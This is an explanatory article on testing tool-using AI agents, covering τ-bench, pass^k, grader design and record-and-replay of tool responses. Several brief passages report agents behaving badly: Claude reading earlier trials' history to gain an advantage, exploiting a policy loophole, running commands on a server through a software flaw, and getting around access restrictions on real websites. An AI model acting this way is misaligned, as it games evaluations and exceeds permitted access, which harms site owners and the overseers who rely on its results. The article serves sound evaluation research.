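# Testing tool-using AI agents with recorded tool responses, simulated users and calibrated judges

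## What a test of a tool-using agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it answers or stops. A tool is any program the model can reach, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software, answer support requests and change business records, and they need to know how often an agent does its job properly before they release it. Measuring this is harder than testing ordinary software, which mostly gives the same output for the same input, so one run settles whether a test passes. It is also harder than grading a language model's answer to a single question, because an agent acts over many steps on systems and people that respond to it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining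 an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

### The agent loop

For example, an online shop's support agent might have three tools. `get_order` looks up an order, `check_policy` returns the shop's refund rules, and `issue_refund` sends money back. A customer has bought a $40 kettle and a $25 lamp and wants to return only the lamp.

The customer writes that the lamp in order 1182 is the wrong colour and asks for a refund. The model receives this message along with its standing instructions and a list of the tools, and it produces a tool call, `get_order(1182)`. The tool call is only structured text, so a surrounding program, the harness, reads it, runs the lookup and adds the tool response to the conversation. The response lists two items and their prices, and shows that the order was delivered nine days ago. The model then reads the whole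 conversation, now including the tool response, and calls `check_policy`. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, once the customer has confirmed the amount, so the agent offers to refund $25 to the original card and asks the customer to confirm. The customer agrees. The agent calls `issue_refund` for the lamp and $25, receives a confirmation number, tells the customer that the money is on its way, and stops.

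*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes the loop in general form. At each step, the model reads a context that holds everything so far and generates a response. The environment returns a result, and both go into the context for the next step. The full record, from the first instruction to the last message, is called the trajectory. The refund above has five model outputs and three tool responses. Every output depends on all the earlier ones, so a small difference near the start can change the rest of the run. If the model had opened by asking why the customer disliked the lamp, the customer might have mentioned a scratch on the kettle, and the conversation would have turned to a different refund.

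The agent could get this wrong in many ways, such as by refunding all $65 or refunding the lamp before the customer has agreed. It might also tell the customer that the money is coming without ever calling `issue_refund`. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for practitioners, separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. A flight-booking agent can write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

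*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test of 507 business tasks. One typical scenario is a request to refund part of an order. The agent has to find the right item, check that it is eligible, obtain any missing confirmation and change nothing else.

### Four parts, and why each one varies

A test of the shop's agent has four parts: the agent, the tools, a user and a grader. The grader decides whether the agent succeeded, and may be code, a person, or a second language model, called a judge. The tester writes a task, which is a test case with a starting state and success criteria, and runs the agent on it several times. Each attempt is called a trial. One trial is rarely enough, because any of the four parts may behave differently the next time.

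The language model in an agent writes in small pieces of text called tokens and draws each one from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw, and at temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely token. In practice, runs can still differ, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change a token. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, ten times each, on 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Within a single configuration, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs one looked at, and temperature 0 did not remove this spread. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Unlike a support agent's work, these tasks involved no customer, and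 automated software tests did the grading, so the spread came only from the agent and its computing environment.

Tool responses vary because the data behind them changes. Order 1182 is nine days past delivery today. Next month it will be outside the refund window, and the correct response will be to refuse a refund. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that live search results and tool responses can differ from run to run, so a wrong outcome does not by itself show a fault in the model. Trials can also interfere with each other. If the first trial refunds the lamp and nobody resets the database, the second trial starts with the lamp already refunded. In Anthropic's own testing, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials.

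Users react to what the agent does. One customer accepts the offer of $25, another decides to return the kettle too, and another asks why shipping is not included. Real customers are not available for every test run, so testers commonly have a language model play the customer. This simulated user's replies are randomly sampled, so they can vary between runs, and it also makes mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate of 40% for one widely used simulated shopper, with critical errors at 12%.

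The last part of a test is the grader, which people tend to trust more than they should. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) scored 2,160 customer-service runs and found that a judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56.2% of the time. Code is more consistent, but it grades against an answer key that somebody has to write, and keys contain mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the customer asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent correctly reported $708, the sum of $402 and $306, but failed the task because the key listed $1,628, which included the flights the customer had asked to cancel.

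### τ-bench

Much of the later research builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the company Sierra whose name is short for tool-agent-user interaction. *τ-bench* brought the four parts together in a single design. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools that read and write a database, and a language model plays the customer. The benchmark covers two domains.

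| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Database | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |

In an airline example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to switch a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The customer has private instructions that describe who they are and what they want. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changes to these tickets but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the customer booked the day before. The agent therefore declines the change and offers to cancel and rebook, and the customer replies that a cancellation will do. A trial succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed.

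The benchmark starts each trial with the database in the same state, uses deterministic code for the tools, and grades the result by comparing it with a stored answer. The agent runs at temperature 0 and the model playing the customer runs at temperature 1. Trials of the same task therefore differ only in the text the two models produce, which makes the benchmark suitable for studying consistency.

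In 2024 the best model on τ-bench, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. Sierra reports that frontier models now routinely exceed 80% on the first attempt in these domains. Its successor benchmark, τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools and may have to switch off airplane mode on a phone, for example. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with tests of voice agents and of agents that must search a company's documents, and Sierra also repaired many of the older tasks. According to Princeton HAL's results page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, so old airline scores partly reflect errors in the test.

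### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A shop that processes thousands of refunds has little use for an agent that can get a refund right on a good day. For such settings Yao and colleagues proposed a measure they call pass^k, read "pass hat k". It is the probability that k independent trials of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, counts the successes c, and computes for each task

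C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The denominator counts every possible set of k trials, and the numerator counts the sets that contain only successes.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 6 out of 8 trials. Its estimated chance of success in a single trial is 6/8, or 75%. The 8 trials contain C(8,3) = 56 possible sets of three, of which C(6,3) = 20 contain no failure, so pass^3, the estimated chance that three trials all succeed, is 20/56, or about 36%.

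Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which has a 0.75³, or 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. This calculation is correct if 75% is the agent's true rate, but eight trials yield only an estimate of that rate. Cubing the estimate gives too high a result on average, because cubing enlarges overestimates by more than it shrinks underestimates. The formula with C(c,k) avoids this bias.

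An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. Its estimate is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). For the same eight trials, pass@3 is 100%, because only two failed and so any three must include a success. The measure is useful when a programmer can generate several solutions, test them all and keep one that works, but a customer asking for a refund can't choose among several attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues treat pass@k as an optimistic bound on what an agent can do and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

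The distance between the two can be very large. Li and colleagues ran each Thinkingbox task 20 times per model:

| Model | One trial | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B reached 89.4% on pass@20, so it solved nearly every task at least once in twenty trials, but it solved very few dependably. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 grows from nine points on one trial to thirty when all twenty trials must succeed. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed twenty times in a row about three times in ten thousand. Its actual rate of 47.5% is possible only because it almost always succeeds on a large share of the tasks and its failures are concentrated in the rest.

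In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success. For a task with success rate p, they compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The refund agent, at 75%, scores 0.25. Because an agent that always fails scores 1, the score should be reported with the success rate. The researchers combined this score with other measures, such as robustness to rephrased requests, and found across 15 models that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

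### Before release, after release, and the price of control

The tests described so far are offline evaluation, which takes place before release on prepared tasks. Online evaluation measures the released agent on real traffic. One form is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of the agent and compares the outcomes. Anthropic describes the strengths and weaknesses of each method. Offline tests can run after every code change without affecting customers, but they create false confidence if the tasks do not resemble real use. Monitoring live traffic shows what customers actually do, but problems reach them before the company learns of them. A/B tests measure real outcomes but take days or weeks and need enough traffic. Live traffic also has no answer key, as Im notes, so a person or an automated judge has to decide whether each refund was correct.

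These differences reflect a trade-off. Fixing part of a test makes runs comparable but also makes the test less realistic. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wing sections because both face the same airflow, but the results may not hold in other conditions. If a tester freezes the response to `get_order`, two versions of the refund agent will face the same order, but neither will face one that changes halfway through the conversation. If the tester scripts the customer's messages, the customer may say yes to a question the agent never asked. With a fixed answer key, an agent can fail because it found a solution the tester didn't expect. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one.

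Researchers can sometimes measure what a test loses when part of it is controlled. Barres and colleagues first let agents in the telecom domain operate every tool themselves, with no customer to guide. When they put the customer back, success on a single trial fell by around 20%. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues traced about 80% of failed trials, averaged over 14 models, to trouble with tools. The agent either failed to recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, or carried on as if the action had worked. A test in which every tool call succeeds would miss most of those failures.

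## Writing tasks and success criteria

The tester writes a task's starting state, request and success criteria before running the agent, and a mistake in any of them will look like a mistake by the agent.

### From a refund request to a test case

The shop's tester first defines the starting state. The parcel with order 1182 arrived on 3 March, and the customer has two cards on file and paid with the older one. The tester sets the test's clock to 12 March so that the 30-day refund window is still open whenever the test runs, and restores the same database before every trial. Princeton HAL found that some of τ-bench's airline tasks refer to dates already past, so no agent could do what the customer wanted.

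The next part to write is the request, which consists of the simulated customer's opening message and private instructions for the rest of the conversation: the lamp is the wrong colour, the kettle is fine, and $25 back on the original card is acceptable. If the instructions leave a gap, the simulated customer has to improvise, and the trial may fail for that reason alone. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) judged that 31 of τ-bench's 50 airline instructions and 53 of its 115 retail instructions lacked detail. For example, an instruction might mention paying with "the credit card" when the customer has several.

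The tester then lists what must be true at the end, such as a $25 refund for the lamp, and what must never happen, such as a refund for the kettle or a refund before the customer has agreed to the amount. A grader can check most of this in the final database, but if the agent refunds the lamp and asks for permission afterwards, the database will still look correct. The last step is therefore to choose a grader for each criterion and decide what it will look at.

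Every criterion must follow from something the agent could know. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a benchmark of command-line tasks, often broke this rule. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 28 of the benchmark's tasks, roughly a third, needed repair, and that in 57% of those the instructions did not match the checks. One check required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, a requirement the instructions never mentioned. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation group METR in which the instructions were to reach a certain score, but only agents that exceeded it passed. As a result, models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

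### How τ-bench decides success

τ-bench grades almost entirely by the final state. Each task has an answer key with a list of tool calls and, for some tasks, a list of strings. When the conversation ends, the benchmark loads a fresh copy of the database, runs the key's tool calls on it, and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. The two must match exactly. It then searches the agent's messages for each required string. Yao and colleagues write the score as a product,

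r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the databases match and r_output is 1 if every string appears. Both are otherwise 0, so there is no partial credit.

For the lamp, the key would contain one `issue_refund` call and perhaps the string "25". An agent that refunds $65 fails. An agent that looks up the order three times before refunding the lamp passes, since lookups change nothing. An agent that refunds the lamp without asking also passes, even though it broke the shop's policy. The string check is also weak, because the reply "I cannot refund the $25" would pass it.

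One large advantage of comparing the whole database is that it catches changes nobody requested. Many graders check only for the requested change. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs from two benchmarks, added a mistake to each, and checked whether the graders caught it. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the run still passed because no test counted the requests.

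When Abrich repeated a run's final action, the tests gave a confirmed wrong pass in 6 of 48 AppWorld tasks. The same tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich left out or altered requested work, so the weakness was specific to extra changes. For example, a shop that checks only whether a $25 refund exists would miss an agent that paid it twice. A check on the number of new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs. Because these edits were deliberate, they don't show how often agents make such mistakes, but the mistake is realistic. In AppWorld's own baseline results, 29 failed runs sent the same payment request twice.

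### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They checked whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the ability the task is meant to measure, and whether a pass from the grader means that the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten had faults of the first kind, and seven had faults of the second.

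τ-bench includes requests that the agent ought to refuse, such as changing a ticket that the rules say nobody can change. The correct final database is then the original one, and an agent that does nothing leaves it that way. The researchers tested two agents with no ability at all:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that returns nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Agent that outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

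The second agent passes a few more tasks because its output contains whatever string the grader checks for. On the airline tasks, the agent that returned nothing scored 38%, above GPT-4o's 35%. Its lead widens under pass^k as k grows, because it behaves the same way every time and stays at 38%, while a real agent's score falls.

Cuadron and colleagues estimated that errors in τ-bench's answer keys limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail, and that the same errors carried over into τ²-bench. Three corrected versions now exist. Cuadron and colleagues released τ-Bench Verified, which has repaired keys and clearer instructions and policies. Princeton HAL removed the faulty airline tasks instead, leaving 26, so each remaining task is worth almost four percentage points. The most complete version is τ³-bench, in which Sierra combined Amazon's corrections with others from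 the community. Harbor's page for running the benchmark, *tau3-bench*, lists 375 tasks in four domains. Scores from different versions are not comparable because the tasks differ.

Even with better answer keys, an agent that does nothing can pass a task where it should refuse a request, because the correct final database is the unchanged one. The task must also require the agent to do something visible, such as telling the customer why the shop can't give a refund.

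### When the policy allows two answers

An exact match assumes that each task has one correct ending. Cao (2026) found in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that the airline policy in τ²-bench does not always support this assumption. One clause lets the agent compensate a customer for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". This may mean that the agent must change or cancel the reservation first, or it may only describe the usual order of events. In one trial, GPT-5 took the stricter reading, changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate. The trial failed because the answer key specified the same certificate but unchanged flights.

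Cao identified seven affected tasks out of 50. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of trials on those seven and 64.5% on the others. That comparison includes only 28 trials of the affected tasks, and ambiguity did not cause every failure in them. On one task, all four of Kimi-K2-Thinking's runs ended in tool errors or missing data before the model reached the disputed decision. The individual cases are still convincing because readers can see both meanings in the clause.

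τ³-bench revised all seven tasks but left the policy text unchanged. As a result, two tasks now conflict on whether a customer can upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change its flights. Cao recommends clarifying the policy or accepting more than one ending. A third remedy is to make the tools enforce one interpretation. The retail policy also had two ambiguities, but neither affected any score because the tools reject the calls that would depend on them.

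### Grading the steps along the way

Since a final state can't show whether the agent asked before it acted, a tester may want to grade the agent's steps as well. The crudest way is to require a fixed sequence of tool calls, such as `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`. This would catch an agent that guessed the refund rules, but it would also fail an agent that read the policy before the order, which is just as good. Anthropic found such tests too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the tester did not foresee. It advises grading the result in most cases.

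Cuadron and colleagues offer some support for leaving lookups out of the success criteria. They compared the number of tool calls in each τ-bench trial with the number in a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing call that changes data cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of this difference comes from the grading, however, because τ-bench compares databases and lookups can't change them.

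Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark from Apple, take a more flexible approach. The tester writes milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. Milestones can have an order, but only where the order matters. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. It has four milestones:

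1. Cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts for the right person, either before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message is in the database, with the exact phone number and roughly the expected text.

The grader rates each turn's similarity to each milestone from 0 to 1, then looks for the assignment of milestones to turns that has the highest average similarity and respects the milestones' order. If the trajectory matches a minefield at all, the score becomes 0. One minefield task asks for a calculation that needs the current time, but gives the agent no way to find it. GPT-4 invented a time and called the date-difference tool, so it scored 0. Such a task also needs a milestone, because an agent that did nothing would avoid the minefield.

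This method can require the customer to agree before the refund and leave everything else open. Its errors come from the tester's lists. An agent could do harm that nobody thought to forbid, or fail a milestone it didn't need to meet, such as a contact search when the user has already given the phone number. The average can also overstate an agent's success. An agent that meets three of the four milestones but never sends the message gets most of the credit without completing the user's request.

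### Written rubrics

A tester can also write the criteria as plain sentences and have a judge apply them. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) did this at SAP in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, using what they call grading notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The judge reads the trajectory and decides separately whether the agent satisfied each note. It repeats this several times, and the majority vote decides the result for each note. The score is the share of notes the agent satisfied. The same method works for airline bookings and phone settings, without a new database check for each.

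The judge in this design has access to the trajectory but not to the system behind it. If `issue_refund` returns a confirmation number and the payment system then drops the refund, the judge will pass the trial, but a database check will fail it. Judges also make simple mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found one in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Asked about a journey that takes 63 minutes, the agent answered with two legs of 45 and 8 minutes, a total of 53, and the judge marked this correct.

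### Code, judges and people

Anthropic's guide compares code, judges and people as graders. Code is fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, but it rejects valid answers that don't fit the expected pattern. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, the grading code expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's score there rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive harness. A judge can handle free-form answers and tone, but it costs more than code, its verdicts vary, and someone must compare them with those of human graders before relying on it. People give the best verdicts, but they are slow and expensive.

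The guide therefore recommends grading with code wherever that is enough, using a judge where it isn't, and using people mainly to check the judge. It also suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting a judge answer "Unknown" when the trajectory doesn't contain enough information. A tester can combine the results by requiring every grader to pass, setting a threshold on a weighted total, or mixing the two.

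For the refund, the combination should be strict, because good manners do not make up for sending $65. These are the full criteria:

| Criterion | Grader |
|---|---|
| 1. There is exactly one new refund on order 1182, for the lamp, of $25, to the card the customer paid with | Code, from the final database |
| 2. Nothing else in the database has changed, except the lamp's status, logs and timestamps | Code, from the final database |
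| 3. No `issue_refund` call names the kettle or an amount other than $25, even if the tool rejects the call | Code, from the tool calls |
| 4. Before the first `issue_refund` call, the agent stated the amount and the customer agreed | Code finds the call, and a judge reads the messages before it |
| 5. The agent tells the customer that $25 is going back to the original card | Judge |
| 6. The agent says nothing that the policy or a tool response contradicts | Judge |
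| 7. The agent is clear and polite | Judge, reported separately |

A trial passes if it meets the first six criteria. The tester also keeps the result for each criterion, since an agent that finds the right item but never issues the refund is closer to working than one that fails immediately. No criterion requires a call to `get_order` or `check_policy`, because an agent may learn the same facts in another way, and one that skips the calls and guesses will usually fail at least one of the criteria.

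Anthropic also advises testing cases where the agent should not act, because a team that tests only cases where a refund is due may end up with an agent that refunds everything. The tester can copy this task and set the clock to 20 April, 48 days after delivery. The database must then stay unchanged, and the agent must explain that the 30-day window has closed.

### Checking the task before trusting it

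The tester can now find out whether these criteria work by grading a few trajectories with known answers.

The tester should write a reference solution by hand, with the correct conversation and tool calls, then run it and confirm that every grader accepts the result. This shows that the task is possible, but not that the answer key is right. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that the reference answer and its check have in common. If the tester wrongly believes the lamp costs $40 and builds both from that belief, the wrong answer will pass the check.

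An agent that does nothing should fail. On the original refund task it fails criterion 1, because it issues no refund. On the 20 April version it leaves the database correct and fails only because it doesn't give the required explanation. An agent that pastes the entire order record into the chat should fail too. Abrich's method extends this check to agents that do the required work and then take extra actions. The tester takes the reference solution, repeats the `issue_refund` call or changes the customer's address, and confirms that the code detects the change.

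Success criteria should accept any valid route. Suppose `issue_refund` times out, and the agent looks up the order, sees that no refund exists, and tries again. It has made two calls but issued only one refund, so it meets every criterion. A rule that allowed only one `issue_refund` call would have failed it. If capable models fail a task in every trial, Anthropic suspects the task before the models. In Cao's audit, three models failed an airline task in all twelve trials, and the task's policy clause was one of the ambiguous ones.

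Finally, two people who know the shop's rules should grade the same trajectories separately and reach the same verdicts. Suppose a customer opens with "please refund the $25 for my lamp", and the agent does so at once. One expert might say that the customer has already agreed to the amount, and the other that the agent has to state it first. The shop's policy supports both readings because it requires only that the customer confirm the amount. The tester should have the policy's owner add that the agent must state the amount and wait for a yes. Criterion 4 then follows from the rules the agent has read, and the experts can grade the trajectories again.

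## Recording and replaying tool responses

Even a task with sound criteria gives inconsistent results if the agent's tools work on live systems. The right answer may change between runs, and the agent may change something real. A tester can avoid both problems by recording each tool response once and serving it again in later runs, a method called replay. But a recording covers only the calls made in an earlier run, and another agent, or the same agent on another day, will make different ones.

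### Why testers avoid live tools

Live data can change quickly. In the LiveSearch benchmark, the correct answers to 70% of the questions it served changed over three days. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem for individual tool calls in *DynamicMCPBench*. Their agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside services, each of which runs as an MCP server. The researchers resent the calls from 246 recorded runs to the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% returned the same result as before.

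Almost all the other calls succeeded but returned something different. Changed interfaces and vanished data accounted for 0.4%, so a tester who watches only for errors would miss almost all of these changes. How often results stayed the same also depended heavily on the subject, so a live test would be less stable on some topics than on others. Servers for software development tools gave the same result 90% of the time, compared with 19–25% for servers that search scholarly and government sources.

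The second problem is side effects. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Even a perfect agent would pay out 800 refunds if a shop ran 100 refund tasks eight times each with a live `issue_refund`.

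### Making a recording

Developers usually record tool responses between the harness and the tools. They can put a program there that passes calls through and keeps copies, or mark the tool functions in the agent's own code. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a record-and-replay system for agents, uses the second approach, with a one-line annotation for each function. Recording added 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible next to a model call that takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

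Marking every function matters more than speed, because any function the developer forgets to mark runs live during replay. Missing `check_policy` makes the test less repeatable, but the same mistake with `issue_refund` sends real money. The test environment should therefore have no working credentials for the real payment system.

The tester then runs the task once from its starting state. Someone has to make the first `issue_refund` call for real, so the tester records in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the shop's systems. The lamp refund produces this recording:

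| Tool call | Response |
|---|---|
| `get_order(order=1182)` | Kettle $40, lamp $25, delivered 3 March, paid with card A, no refunds |
| `check_policy(topic="refunds")` | 30 days from delivery, and the customer must confirm the amount |
| `issue_refund(order=1182, item="lamp", amount=25, card="A", reason="wrong colour")` | Refund confirmed, with a reference number |

Each entry should also include its position in the run, the time and the tool's version. The recording should include errors and timeouts too, since the agent has to respond to them. The tester also stores the starting state, the test's clock and the version of the shop's policy, because the responses don't make sense without them.

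Customer records contain names, addresses and card numbers, and a recording often ends up in a code repository where many people can read it. Chawla and Koul remove such values before anything is written to disk. Each value must always get the same replacement, and different values must get different ones. For example, the agent has to copy the correct card number from the `get_order` response into `issue_refund`, and the customer has two cards. If the tester replaces both numbers with "REDACTED", no agent can choose correctly and no grader can tell whether it did. Replacing them with "card A" and "card B" protects the customer equally well and still lets the agent complete the task. During replay, the program must apply the same replacements to the agent's new calls before it looks them up.

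Finally, the tester replays the reference solution. Every call should get a recorded response, and the solution should pass every grader. Kamiński and colleagues applied a similar check to the 750 tasks in their main study and found 104 whose reference run did not fully produce the required effects. Those 104 were 4.3 times as likely as the rest to be failed by every model.

Replay also changes what graders can check. The recorded response to `issue_refund` confirms a refund, but no database has changed, so every agent would fail a check of the final database. The tester has to check the tool calls instead: the agent must have made exactly one successful `issue_refund` call, for the lamp, $25 and card A, and called no other tool that changes data. This check is weaker because it misses any change the tool makes internally, such as also refunding the shipping cost.

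### Finding the right response

When the agent makes a call during replay, the program builds a lookup key from the call and searches the recording for that key. A common key combines the tool's name, the arguments and an occurrence number, which counts how many times the agent has made this call so far. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), a tool for testing how agents handle faults, uses a key of this form.

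Arguments cause the most trouble. Suppose the agent makes the right refund but gives the reason as "customer says the colour is wrong", which differs from the wording in the recorded call. The lookup fails, even though the call would have had the same effect in the real shop. A tool call with no recorded response is called a cache miss. Writing the amount as 25.00 or putting the order number 1182 in quotation marks could also cause one.

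The remedy is to normalise the arguments before comparing them. The program sorts them by name, converts numbers and dates to one format, fills in default values, and drops fields that do not affect the result. The tester has to decide which differences to ignore for each tool. The reason for a refund does not affect the result of `issue_refund`, but a free-text search tool may return quite different results for two similar phrases.

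Kamiński and colleagues use approximate matching instead. Their program compares a call with the recorded ones field by field and serves a response if the similarity reaches 0.75. This allows for many harmless variations, but similar calls can have very different consequences. If the program counted the share of matching fields, an agent that requested a $65 refund instead of $25 would still match on three fields out of four (the order, the item and the card) and would receive the confirmation for a $25 refund. A grader that checks the amount in the call would still fail the trial, but the rest of the conversation would be based on the wrong refund. Exact matching is safer for any tool that changes data.

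The key includes an occurrence number because the same call can return different responses at different times. Suppose the agent checks its work, as many careful agents do, by calling `get_order(1182)` again after the refund. If the key contained only the name and arguments, the program would return the response recorded before the refund, which lists no refunds. The agent might then tell the customer that the refund failed, or issue it a second time. It would fail because of a flaw in the test, even though it behaved sensibly.

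With an occurrence number, the second `get_order` is a miss, which is at least honest. However, an agent that looks up the order twice before doing anything will also miss, although the first response would have been perfectly correct. A better key for this task replaces the occurrence number with the number of data-changing calls made so far:

| The agent's behaviour | Name and arguments | With occurrence number | With number of changes so far |
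|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the order twice before the refund | Correct response | Miss | Correct response |
| Reads the order again after the refund | Old state | Miss | Miss |
| Issues the same refund twice | Second confirmation | Miss | Miss |

The last row shows the danger of the simplest key, which would return the same confirmation number twice. The conversation would look normal to a judge even though the agent was paying the customer double. The third key works only if the agent alone changes the data. If a tool reports something that changes by itself, like a parcel's location, the tester has to go back to counting occurrences.

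Chawla and Koul's Chronicle ignores a call's arguments and returns each function's recorded responses in order. It raises an error if the number of calls differs from the recording. An agent that asked for order 1128 by mistake would therefore receive order 1182 if the recorded call was for order 1182. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that the check also would not detect two calls to different functions changing places. This design suits their purpose of repeating one known run up to a chosen point, but it would be a poor way to compare two agents.

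### When nothing matches

Some calls will have no matching recording whichever key is used, so the tester has to decide in advance what the program does when that happens. It can stop the run, return an error to the agent, or get a response from another source.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report on an open-source recorder for agent runs, describes a strict version of stopping. By default, any divergence from the recording makes the replay fail, including a call with no recorded response or a recorded response that the agent never uses. Failing a run for an unused response would be wrong when scoring the refund agent, whose criteria deliberately allow it to skip `check_policy`. It makes sense when investigating an incident, because the investigator wants to know that the replay followed the original run. A permissive setting lets the run continue and logs each divergence.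 The report contains no new experiments, so it doesn't show how often real agents trigger these failures.

Returning an error keeps the conversation going, and an agent may recover by trying a call that is in the recording. But the error is false, so if the second `get_order` fails, the agent may apologise for a system outage that never happened, and the judge will mark the apology as a false statement. The test then measures how the agent copes with broken tools, which is useful to know, but not whether it can handle a refund.

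There are several ways to fill in a response. Kamiński and colleagues note that some earlier benchmarks return the most similar recorded response. A tester can also have a language model write one. AgentCheck sends calls to the real tools once the agent has left the recorded path. That works for looking up public facts, but it creates a contradiction in the refund task, because the frozen `issue_refund` changed nothing and a live `get_order` would show no refund.

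Live calls can also do harm. NovaFabric classifies calls by what they may change, from nothing to outside systems. When a call has no recording and reads or changes anything, NovaFabric runs it only if the operator has permitted its class. It puts every MCP call in the class "unknown", which needs its own permission.

When scoring an agent, the most defensible choice is to stop at the first tool call that has no recorded response and count the trial as a third outcome, separate from success and failure. The tester then knows how many trials could not be scored because the recording lacked a response. If the program fills in missing responses without reporting it, the tester cannot recover that number later.

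### What happens to agents that take a new route

DynamicMCPBench shows, on a large scale, the consequences of returning errors. To build it, Kamiński and colleagues had one language model propose a realistic goal for a set of MCP servers and another pursue it with live tools. If the second model succeeded, a model from a different family turned the recorded run into a task with checkpoints, which are effects that any correct solution should produce. When several tools would do the same job, the checkpoint can list them all. In a task that compares Apple, Microsoft and Google, the original run fetched a year of share prices with `download`, but the checkpoint also accepts `get_price_history`.

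As in ToolSandbox, a task can also forbid certain actions and require some effects to occur in a set order. The scorer checks the agent's calls, the tools' responses and their order, without using a judge. It does not compare the agent's final answer with a stored one, because live data would soon make stored answers out of date and reviewers found the reference answer fully correct only 79% of the time. An agent can therefore fetch the right figures, report them wrongly and still pass.

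The researchers tested 24 models on 750 tasks across 121 servers and scored them by pass^3. Scores ranged from 7% to 51%, and all 24 models failed the same 31% of the tasks. The models averaged 39% on tasks that need a chain of one or two tool calls, 23% on those that need three or four, and 13% on those that need five or more.

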